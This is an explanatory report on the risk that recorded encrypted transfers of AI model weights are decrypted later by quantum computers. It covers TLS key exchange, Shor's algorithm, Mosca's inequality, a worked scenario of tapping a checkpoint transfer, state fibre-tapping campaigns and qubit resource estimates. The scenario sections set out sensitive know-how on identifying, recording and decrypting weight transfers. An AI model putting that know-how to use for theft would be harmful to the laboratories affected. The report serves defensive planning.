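# Post-quantum cryptography and the risk that recorded AI model weights are decrypted later

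## Encryption, quantum computers and recording traffic for later

Post-quantum cryptography designs public-key methods that run on ordinary computers and that even a quantum computer should be unable to break. It is urgent largely because of an attack that can begin before such a quantum computer exists. An adversary copies encrypted traffic today and stores it until a quantum computer or new mathematics can decrypt it. Security engineers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Military secrets and health data are the usual examples of data worth storing that long. The weights of the most capable AI models are a newer and more unusual candidate, since they are among the most valuable files a company owns but lose their value quickly.

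### What the weights are and why they travel

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output is good, and the final weights hold nearly all the value that training produced. The code that runs them is short by comparison. A thief who has the weights and enough chips can therefore run the model without the developer's permission and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

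The size of a model's weight file is the number of parameters times the space each one takes. One trillion parameters take up 1 terabyte at 8 bits (one byte) each, or 2 terabytes at 16 bits. A single hard disk can hold either.

Model weights are harder to guard because they are copied between sites. During training, a cluster regularly saves a copy, called a checkpoint, so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work, and these copies may be stored in another building or region. After training, the developer sends the model to the data centres that answer users' requests. There are usually several, because one site rarely has enough chips and distant users want quick answers. The same transfers happen for every new version. Someone could tap the fibre between sites, in which case only encryption would keep the weights secret.

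### The two steps of an encrypted connection

The most common protocol for encrypting a connection is Transport Layer Security (TLS), which also protects ordinary web pages. The July 2026 edition of the standard, Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, divides TLS into two parts. In the handshake, two machines agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity. The record protocol then uses those keys to encrypt the data.

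The second part is symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data, usually with a cipher called AES. It is fast enough for terabytes, but both machines need the key, and at the start they share only a line that others may be listening to. The first part, the key exchange, lets them agree on a secret key over that line. Its classic form is the Diffie–Hellman exchange, which can be shown with small numbers.

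Both machines publicly agree on a prime number, 11, and a base, 2. All arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 11.

1. The sender picks a secret number, 8, computes 2⁸ = 256, and sends the remainder, 3.
2. The receiver picks a secret number, 9, computes 2⁹ = 512, and sends the remainder, 6.
3. The sender raises the 6 it received to its own secret power: 6⁸ leaves the remainder 4.
4. The receiver raises the 3 it received to its own secret power: 3⁹ also leaves the remainder 4.

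Both now hold 4, because both have computed 2 to the power 8 × 9. Neither of them sent the 4. An eavesdropper has seen 11, 2, 3 and 6, but combining them does not help, because multiplying 3 by 6 gives 2 to the power 8 + 9, which is the wrong number. Either secret exponent would be enough to compute 4, but the eavesdropper has neither.

Recovering the exponent from the result is called finding a discrete logarithm. *Post-Quantum Security* (Barzen and Leymann, 2024) gives an example with the same small prime, 11. Dividing 2⁴, or 16, by 11 leaves a remainder of 5, so the discrete logarithm of 5 to the base 2 is 4. With a prime this small, anyone can list the powers of 2 until they find the right one. Real exchanges use primes hundreds of digits long, or replace the powers with repeated addition of points on an elliptic curve, and no published method on ordinary computers finds the exponent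 in a useful time.

The machines then use a fixed procedure to turn the shared number into the session key, the symmetric key for this one connection. In TLS, the two public numbers, called key shares, travel unencrypted in the opening messages because no key exists yet. Nearly everything after them is encrypted. Rescorla also notes that TLS does not hide the length of the data it carries, so a very large transfer stands out in a recording even though its content stays secret.

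Older connections could instead use RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring. The server publishes the product of two large primes, the client encrypts a secret with it, and only someone who knows the primes can decrypt the secret. In Barzen and Leymann's toy example, the public number is 2773 and the primes are 47 and 59. Anyone who later obtained the server's single private key could decrypt every past session that had relied on it. TLS 1.3 dropped this use of RSA. Each full handshake now uses fresh secret numbers, so stealing a server's long-term key does not expose old sessions, a property called forward secrecy.

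### What Shor's algorithm does

In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor presented a quantum method that solves both factoring and discrete logarithms. The method, described in his paper *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, looks for a repeating pattern in the powers of a number rather than searching for factors directly.

Shor's own small case is the number 33. Take the powers of 5 and keep only the remainder after division by 33. The tenth power leaves 1, and from there the sequence repeats, so the period is 10. Halve it: 5⁵ leaves 23. Subtract 1 to get 22, and the largest number that divides both 22 and 33 is 11, which is a factor. (Some starting numbers fail, for instance when the period is odd. One then tries another.)

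An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period, which for a number of cryptographic size is astronomically long. The quantum computer does that one step:

- It puts a register into a superposition, a combined state of all possible exponents at once, and computes the corresponding powers in a second register.
- A measurement at this point would return one random exponent and its power, which is useless. The machine first applies a Fourier transform, which makes the wrong answers largely cancel and the right ones reinforce each other.
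- The measured value then probably lies close to a multiple of the register's size divided by the period. With a register of 256 values and a period of 10, that means multiples of 25.6.
- Suppose the result is 77. The fraction 77/256 is very nearly 3/10, and an ordinary computer reads the period, 10, off the denominator.

The work a quantum computer must do to factor a number grows only slightly faster than the square of the number's length. Doubling the length of an RSA key therefore gives a quantum attacker only a little over four times as much work, which isn't enough to protect it. *Post-Quantum Cryptography for Engineers* (Banerjee, Reddy.K and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the body that maintains the internet's technical standards, says a safe RSA key would have to be many gigabytes long. A variant of the method finds discrete logarithms, so both the prime-number and elliptic-curve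 versions of Diffie–Hellman can be broken too.

All this requires a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, meaning one large and reliable enough to run the algorithm on keys in real use. None existed when Banerjee and colleagues published in June 2026, but estimates of how many qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) it would need have kept falling.

### Why AES survives

Because AES has no hidden period to find, the best general quantum attack on it is a search through the keys using Grover's algorithm. *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search* (Grover, 1996) explains the method with a telephone directory in random order. To find the owner of a given number among N entries, an ordinary computer has to look at about half of them, while Grover's algorithm needs roughly the square root of N steps. It begins with every entry equally likely, and each round makes the right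 one a little more likely. Grover also cites a proof that no quantum method can do fundamentally better when the list has no structure.

A 128-bit AES key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and the square root of that is 2⁶⁴. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) repeats the common claim, based on this square root, that a quantum computer cuts AES-128 to 64 bits of security. The claim sounds alarming because ordinary computers can search 64-bit keys if enough of them share the work.

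It is misleading, because Grover's steps have to run one after another. As Banerjee and colleagues point out, 256 quantum computers running Grover's algorithm finish a search only 16 times sooner than one, whereas 256 ordinary computers finish 256 times sooner. In *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda calculates that, even on generous assumptions about speed, finding one key would take about 140 trillion quantum circuits running in parallel for ten years. By the same reckoning, breaking AES-128 takes about 4 × 10²³ times as much computation as breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key with Shor's algorithm. Better engineering will not close that gap, but a flaw in AES could, and the US standards institute NIST makes its own assurance that AES-128 will stay secure for decades conditional on no such flaw being found.

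### What the recorder has to capture

A recording of an encrypted transfer of model weights contains a few hundred bytes of key shares from the start of the connection, followed by a terabyte or more of AES ciphertext. The AES encryption is likely to withstand a direct attack, but Shor's algorithm would recover the secret behind the key shares, which is enough to derive the AES keys and decrypt the weights. A longer transfer is no harder to break, and a recording that starts just after a full handshake is probably worthless because it lacks the key shares.

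Blanco-Romero, Almenares Mendoza and colleagues (2026), in *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks*, simulated the whole attack on a test machine. They had no quantum computer, so they altered the encryption software to save the secret number that one would recover. A separate program, given only that number and the recorded packets, rebuilt the session keys and decrypted the data in all four protocols they tried, including TLS 1.3 and SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines and copy files. The experiment doesn't show when anyone will be able to recover the secret number, but it establishes that this is the only missing step.

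Forward secrecy uses fresh secrets for each session, so a quantum attacker must do one computation per session instead of one per server. This is a real burden for an agency that wants to read millions of intercepted messages, but a slight one for a thief who wants a single file, if the whole file went through one connection.

Recording traffic requires access to the line and somewhere to store the data. Blanco-Romero and colleagues conclude that storage is cheap enough for a state to ignore the expense, but their model leaves out the cost of access, which is probably the harder requirement to meet. Traffic on the public internet sometimes passes through the wrong networks. Mothukuri and Parizi describe two cases. In April 2020, the Russian operator Rostelecom drew in traffic meant for Google, Amazon and other American companies for an hour, and in June 2019, traffic for several European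 mobile networks ran through China Telecom for more than two hours. Both may have been configuration mistakes, and neither is evidence that anyone kept a copy. A passive tap on a fibre would leave even less of a trace than these incidents did.

### Why signatures are a separate problem

Shor's algorithm also breaks the digital signatures in common use, with different consequences. In the TLS 1.3 handshake, the server signs the messages exchanged so far, which proves to the client that it is talking to the right machine. An attacker who can forge that signature in 2035 can then impersonate the server, and might trick a laboratory into sending its newest weights to the wrong place. The forgery cannot affect a session recorded in 2026, because the client checked the signature at the time. It also doesn't help decrypt the recording, because the signing key plays no part in producing the session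 key and cannot be used to compute the secret exponents that would.

Signatures have to be safe by the time a quantum computer can break them, but the key exchange has to be replaced earlier, by as many years as the secret must last. Some signatures also need an early start, for other reasons. Banerjee and colleagues mention signatures on firmware that will run for decades, and those that depend on root keys built into devices that are hard to update. The key exchange is also easier to replace, often by changing only one software library, and NIST standardized a replacement, ML-KEM, in 2024.

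### Mosca's inequality

How large that margin must be is the subject of a short formula named after the mathematician Michele Mosca. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that systems meant to keep data confidential for a long time must migrate well before large quantum computers exist. The formula has three quantities, all in years from now:

- x is the shelf life of the data, the time for which it must stay secret after it is sent.
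- y is the migration time, until the sender has replaced the vulnerable key exchange everywhere.
- z is the time until someone can break that exchange.

Data is at risk if

x + y > z.

Data sent t years from now has to stay secret until year t + x, and someone who recorded it can read it too early if the encryption is broken before then. Vulnerable transfers continue until the migration ends in year y, so the last of them has to stay secret until year y + x. If that is before the encryption is broken in year z, everything sent earlier also stays secret for as long as it needs to.

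Suppose an organisation's state secrets must stay secret for 25 years, it needs 5 years to migrate, and a quantum computer will break its current encryption 15 years from now. Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite expert surveys that gave about even odds of a quantum computer breaking a standard 2048-bit RSA key within 15 years. The secrecy period and the migration add up to 30 years, twice the 15 available. A document sent today becomes readable in year 15, ten years too soon. One sent just before the migration ends must stay secret until year 30, so it becomes readable 15 years too soon. Even migrating overnight would protect only future traffic. To be safe, the organisation should have finished migrating ten years ago, 25 years before the break.

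Banerjee and colleagues measure y from the supplier's first work on the new methods to the day the last old device is switched off, which takes years for most organisations of even moderate size. The value of y is easy to underestimate because installing a software update may take only weeks.

If the secret is short-lived, with x at 2 years and the other figures unchanged, the sum is 2 + 5 = 7, and no recording becomes readable while it still matters. If the break comes in year 5 instead, the inequality holds again, but only transfers from the last two years before the break are at risk, and an organisation that finishes its migration by year 3 loses nothing. The risk to model weights therefore depends heavily on x. The formula assumes that a secret keeps its full value until a fixed date and then has none, whereas a model loses value gradually as better ones appear.

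## One recorded transfer of a model between two data centres

Suppose a laboratory copies a 2-terabyte checkpoint (one trillion parameters at 16 bits each) from the data centre where it trained the model to another that will run it. The file goes over a single TLS 1.3 connection that uses only X25519, a common elliptic-curve form of Diffie–Hellman, for key exchange, with no post-quantum part. At 10 gigabits per second, the copy takes about 27 minutes. An adversary has tapped the fibre and is saving every packet to disk.

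### From the tap to the weights

The recording has to include the whole handshake, which consists of the first two messages, each carrying a 32-byte key share, and the encrypted remainder. In tests by Blanco-Romero and colleagues, a TLS 1.3 handshake was about 2,160 bytes. The adversary has to keep it unaltered, because both machines compute the session keys from the shared secret and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the exact handshake messages. If one byte of the recorded handshake is wrong, the adversary computes the wrong key and finds out only when decryption fails.

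The weights then travel as about 122 million records of up to 16,384 bytes each. Gaps in the recording matter much less here, because each record is decrypted separately, using its position in the sequence. An adversary who misses a packet loses a record or two and can continue after working out how many are missing. Two records hold about 16,000 of the model's trillion parameters, and the model would probably run just as well without them. Encryption adds 22 bytes to each record, so the recording is only about 2.7 gigabytes larger than the file.

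Years later, decryption takes five steps:

1. A quantum computer takes one of the two key shares and returns the secret number behind it.
2. An ordinary computer combines that number with the other key share and gets the shared secret, just as one of the two data centres once did.
3. From the shared secret and the first two messages, it derives the keys for the rest of the handshake and decrypts that.
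4. It now has the complete handshake, from which it derives the session keys.
5. It decrypts the 122 million records with AES.

Blanco-Romero and colleagues carried out steps 2 to 5 and simulated only the first. They checked the results twice, first by comparing the rebuilt keys byte by byte with the ones the software had really used, and then by decrypting the captured traffic with a standard packet-analysis tool. The four protocols differed in how much one broken key opened:

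- **TLS 1.2**, tested in its older RSA mode, fell to the server's private key, which opens every session that relied on it.
- **TLS 1.3** needed one secret number per connection. The same number also opened the first data of a later connection that had resumed the earlier one without a new key exchange.
- **QUIC**, a newer protocol that carries the TLS 1.3 handshake inside its own packets, was no harder. It encrypts even the opening messages, but with keys that anyone can compute from an identifier in the packet.
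- **SSH** needed one secret number for each key exchange, and a long SSH connection can contain many.

All the test traffic stayed inside one machine, so no packets were lost, and the largest transfer in the rekeying tests was only 5 megabytes. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how often a tap on a busy fibre would produce a complete recording.

### Picking the transfer out of the traffic

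TLS hides the content of the checkpoint, but the adversary can still see the network addresses at both ends, the time, the volume of data and usually the name of the server, which the client sends unencrypted in its first message. A newer option, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the name. It works well for a small website that shares its address with thousands of others, but a laboratory's data centre probably has its own addresses, which are enough to identify it.

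The key-exchange method is visible too, because the two machines have to agree on it before they have any keys. Blanco-Romero and colleagues point out that an adversary can therefore discard every session that uses a post-quantum exchange and keep only those that a quantum computer will be able to decrypt. As more of the internet migrates to post-quantum exchange, the sessions worth recording become fewer and easier to find, so a laboratory that migrates late stands out more than it would have a few years earlier.

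The adversary has to guess what the transfer contains. Two terabytes sent between two data centres could be a checkpoint, training text, logs or a database backup. Traffic patterns would help, because checkpoints of one model have nearly the same size each time and leave the training cluster at regular intervals, and a finished model goes to several sites shortly before its public release. But the adversary cannot tell from the outside whether a checkpoint comes from a successful training run or an abandoned one, or whether the laboratory encrypted the file separately before sending it. If it did, breaking TLS would only expose a second layer of encryption.

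### What it costs to keep

Keeping a recording that turns out to be useless costs little. Blanco-Romero and colleagues use a price of $12.16 per terabyte per year for commercial cloud archive storage, which includes staff, power and replacement hardware. At that price, keeping the 2-terabyte recording for ten years costs about $240. Magnetic tape costs a one-time $5.25 per terabyte and lasts more than 50 years, so the same recording needs about $10 of tape. The tape figure excludes the drives and the building, which an intelligence agency with an existing archive has already paid for. Compression can't reduce these costs, because encrypted data looks random.

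The study's main calculation is for a far larger operation: keeping 1% of the world's internet traffic, or 88 million terabytes a year. At the cloud price, this would cost about $1.1 billion for each year's worth, and keeping all the traffic would cost $107 billion. Across 10,000 simulated cases with different prices and session sizes, the estimate for 1% stayed at around a billion dollars. If the collection runs for ten years and nothing is deleted, the total reaches tens of billions, because the early recordings need storage for the whole decade.

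Those sums matter for an agency that wants everyone's messages and cannot tell in advance which will be useful, but someone who wants model weights can watch just a handful of companies. The checkpoint in this example is about one 44-millionth the size of the 1% harvest, and at $10 a copy it would be worth keeping even if the chance of ever reading it were tiny.

### Why refreshing the keys doesn't help in TLS

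An AES key should encrypt only a limited amount of data, so a long connection replaces its key from time to time. The 2018 edition of the TLS 1.3 standard, in a passage reproduced in *Limits on Key Usage*, sets the limit for the usual mode of AES at about 24 million full-size records per key, or roughly 390 gigabytes. The 2-terabyte transfer therefore needs five replacements, which makes six keys in all.

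There is still only one. TLS 1.3 replaces keys with a message called KeyUpdate, and *Updating Traffic Secrets*, which reproduces another passage of the same standard, gives the rule:

next secret = F(current secret),

where F is a public one-way function with no other secret input. One-way means that nobody can run it backwards. If a hacker steals the current key from a server's memory, they still cannot read what the server sent earlier. The adversary with the recording has no need to go backwards. The broken key exchange gives them the first secret, and they apply F five times to get the rest.

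When an SSH connection rekeys, by contrast, the two machines run a complete new Diffie–Hellman exchange with fresh secret numbers, so the quantum computer has to break each exchange separately. Blanco-Romero and colleagues sent 5 megabytes over SSH with the rekeying limit set to 64 kilobytes and counted 37 keys. (Dividing 5 megabytes by 64 kilobytes gives about 80, but OpenSSH, the SSH program they used, counts padding and other overhead towards the limit, so about twice as much real data passes between exchanges.) The extra exchanges made the recording only 2.1% larger, so nearly all the added work falls on the attacker.

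This defence is weak for small secrets. A password usually sits in the first few kilobytes of a connection, so the attacker needs only the first key to read it. The defence works much better for weights, since most of their value depends on having the whole file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), a study of how an intruder could smuggle a model out of a data centre, assumes rather than shows that part of a model is worth far less than all of it. The assumption is sensible, because a model with half its layers missing doesn't run.

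Sending the whole checkpoint at the 64-kilobyte setting would require about 15 million key exchanges. The connection has to pause for each one, so with a round trip of 60 milliseconds, the pauses alone would add about ten days. A new exchange after every gigabyte is more realistic. It would produce 2,000 keys and add about two minutes.

### What parallel connections do

One connection often cannot use the full capacity of a fast long-distance line, so software usually splits a large file and sends the pieces over several connections in parallel. If each connection runs its own key exchange, a transfer over 64 connections uses 64 keys, each of which decrypts only 31 gigabytes of the checkpoint.

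Splitting a transfer over several connections has a smaller effect with SSH, because the number of key exchanges already depends on the amount of data. If n connections carry P bytes in total and each runs a new exchange every R bytes, the adversary has to break roughly P/R keys or n keys, whichever is larger. Splitting the 5-megabyte test over four connections would have raised the number of keys from 37 to about 40. TLS 1.3 has no new exchanges within a connection, so the number of keys depends only on n.

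The table assumes one quantum computer that takes an hour to break each key. Blanco-Romero and colleagues use that speed as an optimistic figure for a future machine.

| How the 2 terabytes travel | Keys to break | Time at one hour per key |
|---|---|---|
| One TLS 1.3 connection, five KeyUpdates | 1 | 1 hour |
| 64 TLS 1.3 connections, each with its own exchange | 64 | 2.7 days |
| 1,000 TLS 1.3 connections, each with its own exchange | 1,000 | 6 weeks |
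| SSH, new exchange every gigabyte | 2,000 | 12 weeks |
| SSH, 64-kilobyte limit | 15 million | 1,700 years |

An adversary with ten quantum computers would need a tenth of the time, since the keys can be broken independently. Parallel connections also slow the adversary less if they resume an earlier session. TLS 1.3 allows a resumed connection either to run a new key exchange or to rely only on a secret from the earlier session. If all 64 connections rely only on that secret, and the adversary also recorded the earlier session, breaking one key is enough to decrypt the whole transfer.

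With the laboratory's ordinary settings, decrypting the transfer would probably take days or weeks of quantum computing rather than an hour. That could matter while quantum computers are scarce and governments have long lists of things to decrypt, but a frontier model would be near the top of many of them. *Extended Key Update for Transport Layer Security (TLS) 1.3* (Rosomakho, 2026) proposes an addition to TLS that would allow more key exchanges by running new ones inside a live connection, as SSH does. It was still a draft in July 2026.

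### Who could get at the fibre

Everything so far assumes that the adversary has tapped the cable. The cost of a tap depends on who the adversary is and where the cable runs, which is why Blanco-Romero and colleagues left it out of their model. A government can order a telephone company in its own country to cooperate, but abroad it has to break into the network or get physical access to the cable.

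States are known to tap cables on a large scale. Blanco-Romero and colleagues cite American oversight reports and analyses of the documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013, and describe programmes that copy traffic from backbone fibres without setting off any alarm. The closest precedent for recording the checkpoint transfer also comes from the Snowden documents, which showed that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had copied traffic from the private links connecting Google's data centres and those connecting Yahoo's. Much of that traffic was unencrypted, so the agencies could read it immediately.

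Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that Chinese state-backed hackers known as Salt Typhoon also broke into the networks of at least nine large American telephone and broadband companies. They included Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, which runs a large long-distance fibre network. A 2022 report commissioned by the US cybersecurity agency CISA had warned that the country's networks could be compromised from anywhere in the world, but CISA kept the report from the public for four years.

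*Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory from the NSA, CISA, FBI and allied agencies, describes the techniques of a hacking group that partly overlaps with Salt Typhoon. The hackers took over backbone routers, which direct traffic between networks, and used the routers' own functions to mirror passing traffic. They also collected packets from particular customers' networks and in some cases changed routing tables to send traffic to machines they controlled. These techniques are nearly all that someone would need to record a checkpoint in transit.

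But the captures were small. In the one case the advisory describes in detail, the hackers filtered for a protocol that network administrators use to log in, probably to steal passwords. They set the capture buffer to 100, which on that kind of router means 100 megabytes. The checkpoint is 20,000 times that size. To record all of it, the hackers would have to mirror it to another machine as it was sent, which would add a second stream of 10 gigabits per second for 27 minutes. That might go unnoticed on a busy backbone, but it is much more conspicuous than copying a few passwords.

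Salt Typhoon's known targets were also different. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that the hackers compromised hundreds of companies to get phone records and intelligence on senior US officials. Neither aim involves storing large encrypted files to decrypt later. The campaign is strong evidence that a state can get into a position to collect model weights, but only weak evidence that any state has collected them.

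Chinese state-owned carriers may also have more direct access. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings Chinese Telecom Companies Infiltrate US Infrastructure*, they kept equipment in American data centres after regulators barred them from selling telephone services in the US. ComplexDiscovery's *Beijing Contests House Salt Typhoon Report as Congress Weighs a Wider Cleanup* gives the committee's figures as ten active sites for China Telecom, entries in 27 facilities for China Mobile and about ten data centres for China Unicom. Many networks exchange traffic in some of these buildings. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, adds that one of the networks involved appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers.

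The committee also counted 108,891 occasions between January 2018 and May 2025 when networks linked to Chinese or Hong Kong carriers wrongly announced that they could deliver traffic for American addresses. It accepts that some may have been configuration errors, and it doesn't claim that anyone recorded or decrypted the traffic. *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who say the accusations have no factual basis. The equipment counts are based partly on the companies' own documents and sworn testimony, so they are more reliable than any conclusion about intent.

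### What private fibre changes

False route announcements only work on the public internet. Large cloud companies mostly send data between their own sites over fibre that they own or lease, so a false announcement doesn't divert that traffic. If the company leases bare fibre and connects its own equipment at both ends, a hacker inside the carrier's routers can't see the data either, because it never passes through them. The adversary then has to reach the cable physically or break into the company's own network equipment. Such a break-in is plausible, since the advisory from NSA, CISA and FBI describes hackers moving from one network to another through private interconnections.

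An adversary who physically taps such a cable has much less sorting to do, because nearly everything on it belongs to one company. The difficulty is the volume of data. A single 400-gigabit channel carries the whole checkpoint in 40 seconds and, if it is busy all day, 4.3 million gigabytes in 24 hours. The tape to store a day's traffic costs about $23,000, which a state can easily afford. Getting that much data away from a manhole or a roadside equipment hut is harder. The adversary would need either their own fast line or a machine on site to pick out the large transfers, and a repair crew could find either one.

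Private fibre therefore rules out the cheap and remote methods of recording the transfer, but not the expensive ones, which the NSA and GCHQ have shown to be possible. It doesn't protect a transfer that has already been recorded. The laboratory can also encrypt the link itself, but that only helps in the long run if the link's keys don't depend on a classical key exchange too.

An adversary who taps the cable has one advantage over an intruder who breaks into a server, which is that the laboratory itself sends the model out. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* treats the model's size as the intruder's main problem, because the intruder has to move terabytes out of the building unnoticed. But the intruder has usable weights the same day, while the adversary on the cable may never be able to decrypt the recording.

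There is no publicly documented case of anyone recording a transfer of model weights. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since a passive tap leaves almost no trace and the thief has no reason to reveal it before they can decrypt the weights. Mothukuri and Parizi note that CISA, the NSA and NIST say only that adversaries may be harvesting encrypted data in their joint guidance, and they attribute the careful wording to the sensitivity of intelligence. The wording is just as consistent with the agencies having no proof.

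## Estimates of when quantum computers will break RSA and elliptic curves

Nobody can yet carry out the quantum step of the attack, which is to recover the secret number behind a real key share. Forecasts of when this will become possible depend on how large a quantum computer the step requires and how far today's machines fall short of that. Researchers call a calculation of the required size a resource estimate.

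### How a resource estimate works

On good hardware, about one gate (an operation on one or two qubits) in a thousand goes wrong, and Shor's algorithm needs many millions of gates in a row. Engineers therefore encode one reliable "logical" qubit in many physical qubits and constantly check them against each other, which shows where an error has occurred without disturbing the stored value. If the physical error rate is below a certain threshold, adding physical qubits makes the logical qubit rapidly more reliable.

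Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, shows the whole calculation for a standard RSA key. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, assumes a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each connected only to its neighbours, with one error per thousand gates and a round of checks every microsecond. He then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. The algorithm needs 1,409 logical qubits. Of these, 1,280 hold the exponent and are idle most of the time.
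2. The most expensive operation is the Toffoli gate, which flips one bit only if two others are both 1. Factoring one key takes about 6.5 billion of them, spread over about nine runs, because each run gives only part of the answer.
3. A run lasts 12 hours. With up to 1,600 logical qubits (including spare workspace) and a million rounds of checks per second, there are 69 trillion chances for a logical qubit to fail. Gidney sets the failure rate at one in 10¹⁵, so that a run has a 93% chance of finishing without an error.
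4. At that rate, an active logical qubit takes 1,352 physical qubits, and an idle one takes 430. Adding 170,352 for the workspace gives 897,864 physical qubits, which he rounds up to a million.
5. Nine runs, with an allowance for failed ones, take about five days. He rounds this up to a week.

### Why the number fell from 20 million

Gidney and Ekerå made the same hardware assumptions six years earlier in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019), so the estimate fell from 20 million qubits to one million entirely because of better methods.

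The largest change is in the arithmetic. The 2019 circuit needed about 6,200 logical qubits, roughly three for each bit of the number it was factoring. In 2024, Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher showed how to avoid holding such long numbers by working with remainders after division by small primes. For example, 12 and 13 can be multiplied using the primes 5, 7 and 11. Dividing 12 by each prime leaves remainders of 2, 5 and 1, and dividing 13 leaves 3, 6 and 2. Multiplying each pair and taking remainders again gives 1, 2 and 2. The only number below 385 (5 × 7 × 11) with those remainders is 156, which is 12 × 13, and none of the multiplications produced a number larger than 30.

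Gidney's version uses about 20,000 primes of 21 bits each, processes them one at a time, and keeps only the top 33 bits of the running total. The result is slightly wrong but preserves the repeating pattern that Shor's algorithm detects. The method of Chevignard and colleagues needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates, which would have made the attack far too slow. Gidney reduced that number more than a hundredfold.

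The other two changes save physical qubits. Most of the logical qubits are now idle, so Gidney can store them three times as densely as active ones by adding a layer of error checks. Toffoli gates use up specially prepared "magic states", and a newer method shrinks each factory that makes them from an area of 15 by 8 logical qubits to 3 by 4.

The smaller machine is slower, though, taking five days instead of eight hours. Multiplying qubits by running time gives about 6.7 million qubit-days for the 2019 attack and 4.5 million for the 2025 one, so the total work fell by only a third. The longer running time would not matter to a thief who has kept a recording for years.

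Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten under the same physical assumptions. Lower estimates followed within a year, but they were for a kind of key that is easier to break or for different hardware.

### Elliptic curves and other kinds of qubit

Most key exchanges use elliptic curves with keys of about 256 bits. These keys are shorter than RSA keys but still safe from ordinary computers, because the best classical attacks on curves are much weaker than those on RSA. Shor's algorithm works well on both, so a quantum computer could break the shorter elliptic-curve keys more easily.

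*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates what a quantum computer would need to break the curve that Bitcoin uses. The team, mostly from Google and including Gidney, has two circuits, one with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates and the other with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. On the same kind of hardware as in Gidney's RSA estimate, either would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, compared with about 9 million in the best earlier estimate. At 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, breaking one key would take 18 to 23 minutes. X25519, the curve in the recorded transfer, works with numbers of almost the same length as Bitcoin's, so breaking it would probably take about the same resources.

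Babbush and colleagues kept the circuits secret so that attackers could not use them. They instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify that they have a circuit of the stated size without seeing it. The proof covers the most resource-intensive step, adding two points on the curve, which the circuit had to do correctly on 9,000 random inputs. It doesn't cover the conversion to physical qubits. According to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026), an independent team published a construction for point addition with similar resource requirements in June 2026, so keeping the circuits secret gained only a few months.

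Other designs need far fewer qubits. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, studied machines that use single atoms, held in place by laser beams, as qubits. The atoms can move during a computation, so any qubit can interact with any other. This reduces the number of physical qubits needed for each stored logical qubit from hundreds to about three. Their smallest machine for breaking a 256-bit curve has about 10,000 atoms. However, these machines are slow. Cain and colleagues assume that each round of error checks takes one millisecond, a thousand times longer than in Google's estimate, and in recent experiments a round took several milliseconds. Their fastest design, with about 26,000 atoms, needs about 10 days per key, and the slowest needs roughly three years.

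The French company Alice & Bob is developing "cat qubits", superconducting circuits that strongly suppress one of the two basic types of error, the bit flip. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, estimate that about 30,000 cat qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic curve in an hour. A typical qubit would have to go about 100 years without a bit flip, which they say is far beyond anything measured so far. For RSA, they calculate that one hour without a bit flip would be enough if the machine had twice as many qubits.

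| Estimate | Hardware | Key | Physical qubits | Time per key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | Superconducting | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney | Superconducting | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues | Superconducting | 256-bit curve | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues | Neutral atoms | RSA-2048 | about 102,000 | 97 days |
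| Cain and colleagues | Neutral atoms | 256-bit curve | about 26,000 | about 10 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | Cat qubits | RSA-2048 | about 23,000 | 3 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | Cat qubits | 256-bit curve | about 30,000 | 1 hour |

The qubit counts are not directly comparable, because a cat qubit of the required quality would be much harder to achieve than one of the qubits in Google's estimate. Babbush and colleagues consider half a million ordinary qubits a better understood and probably more feasible goal than 100,000 with more complicated connections. Most of the researchers behind these estimates work for companies that build quantum computers, and those companies benefit if their own design looks close to success. However, the logical circuits are the easiest part of the estimates for outsiders to check, and several independent groups now agree that about 1,200 to 1,500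 logical qubits are enough.

### How far today's machines are from that

According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the quantum threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum, the best machines of 2026 have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most about a hundred logical ones. Google's estimate of half a million physical qubits is more than 400 times as many. For neutral atoms, Cain and colleagues report error-corrected computation on up to 500 atoms, about a fiftieth of what their 10-day design needs. Other experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms in one array but did not compute with them.

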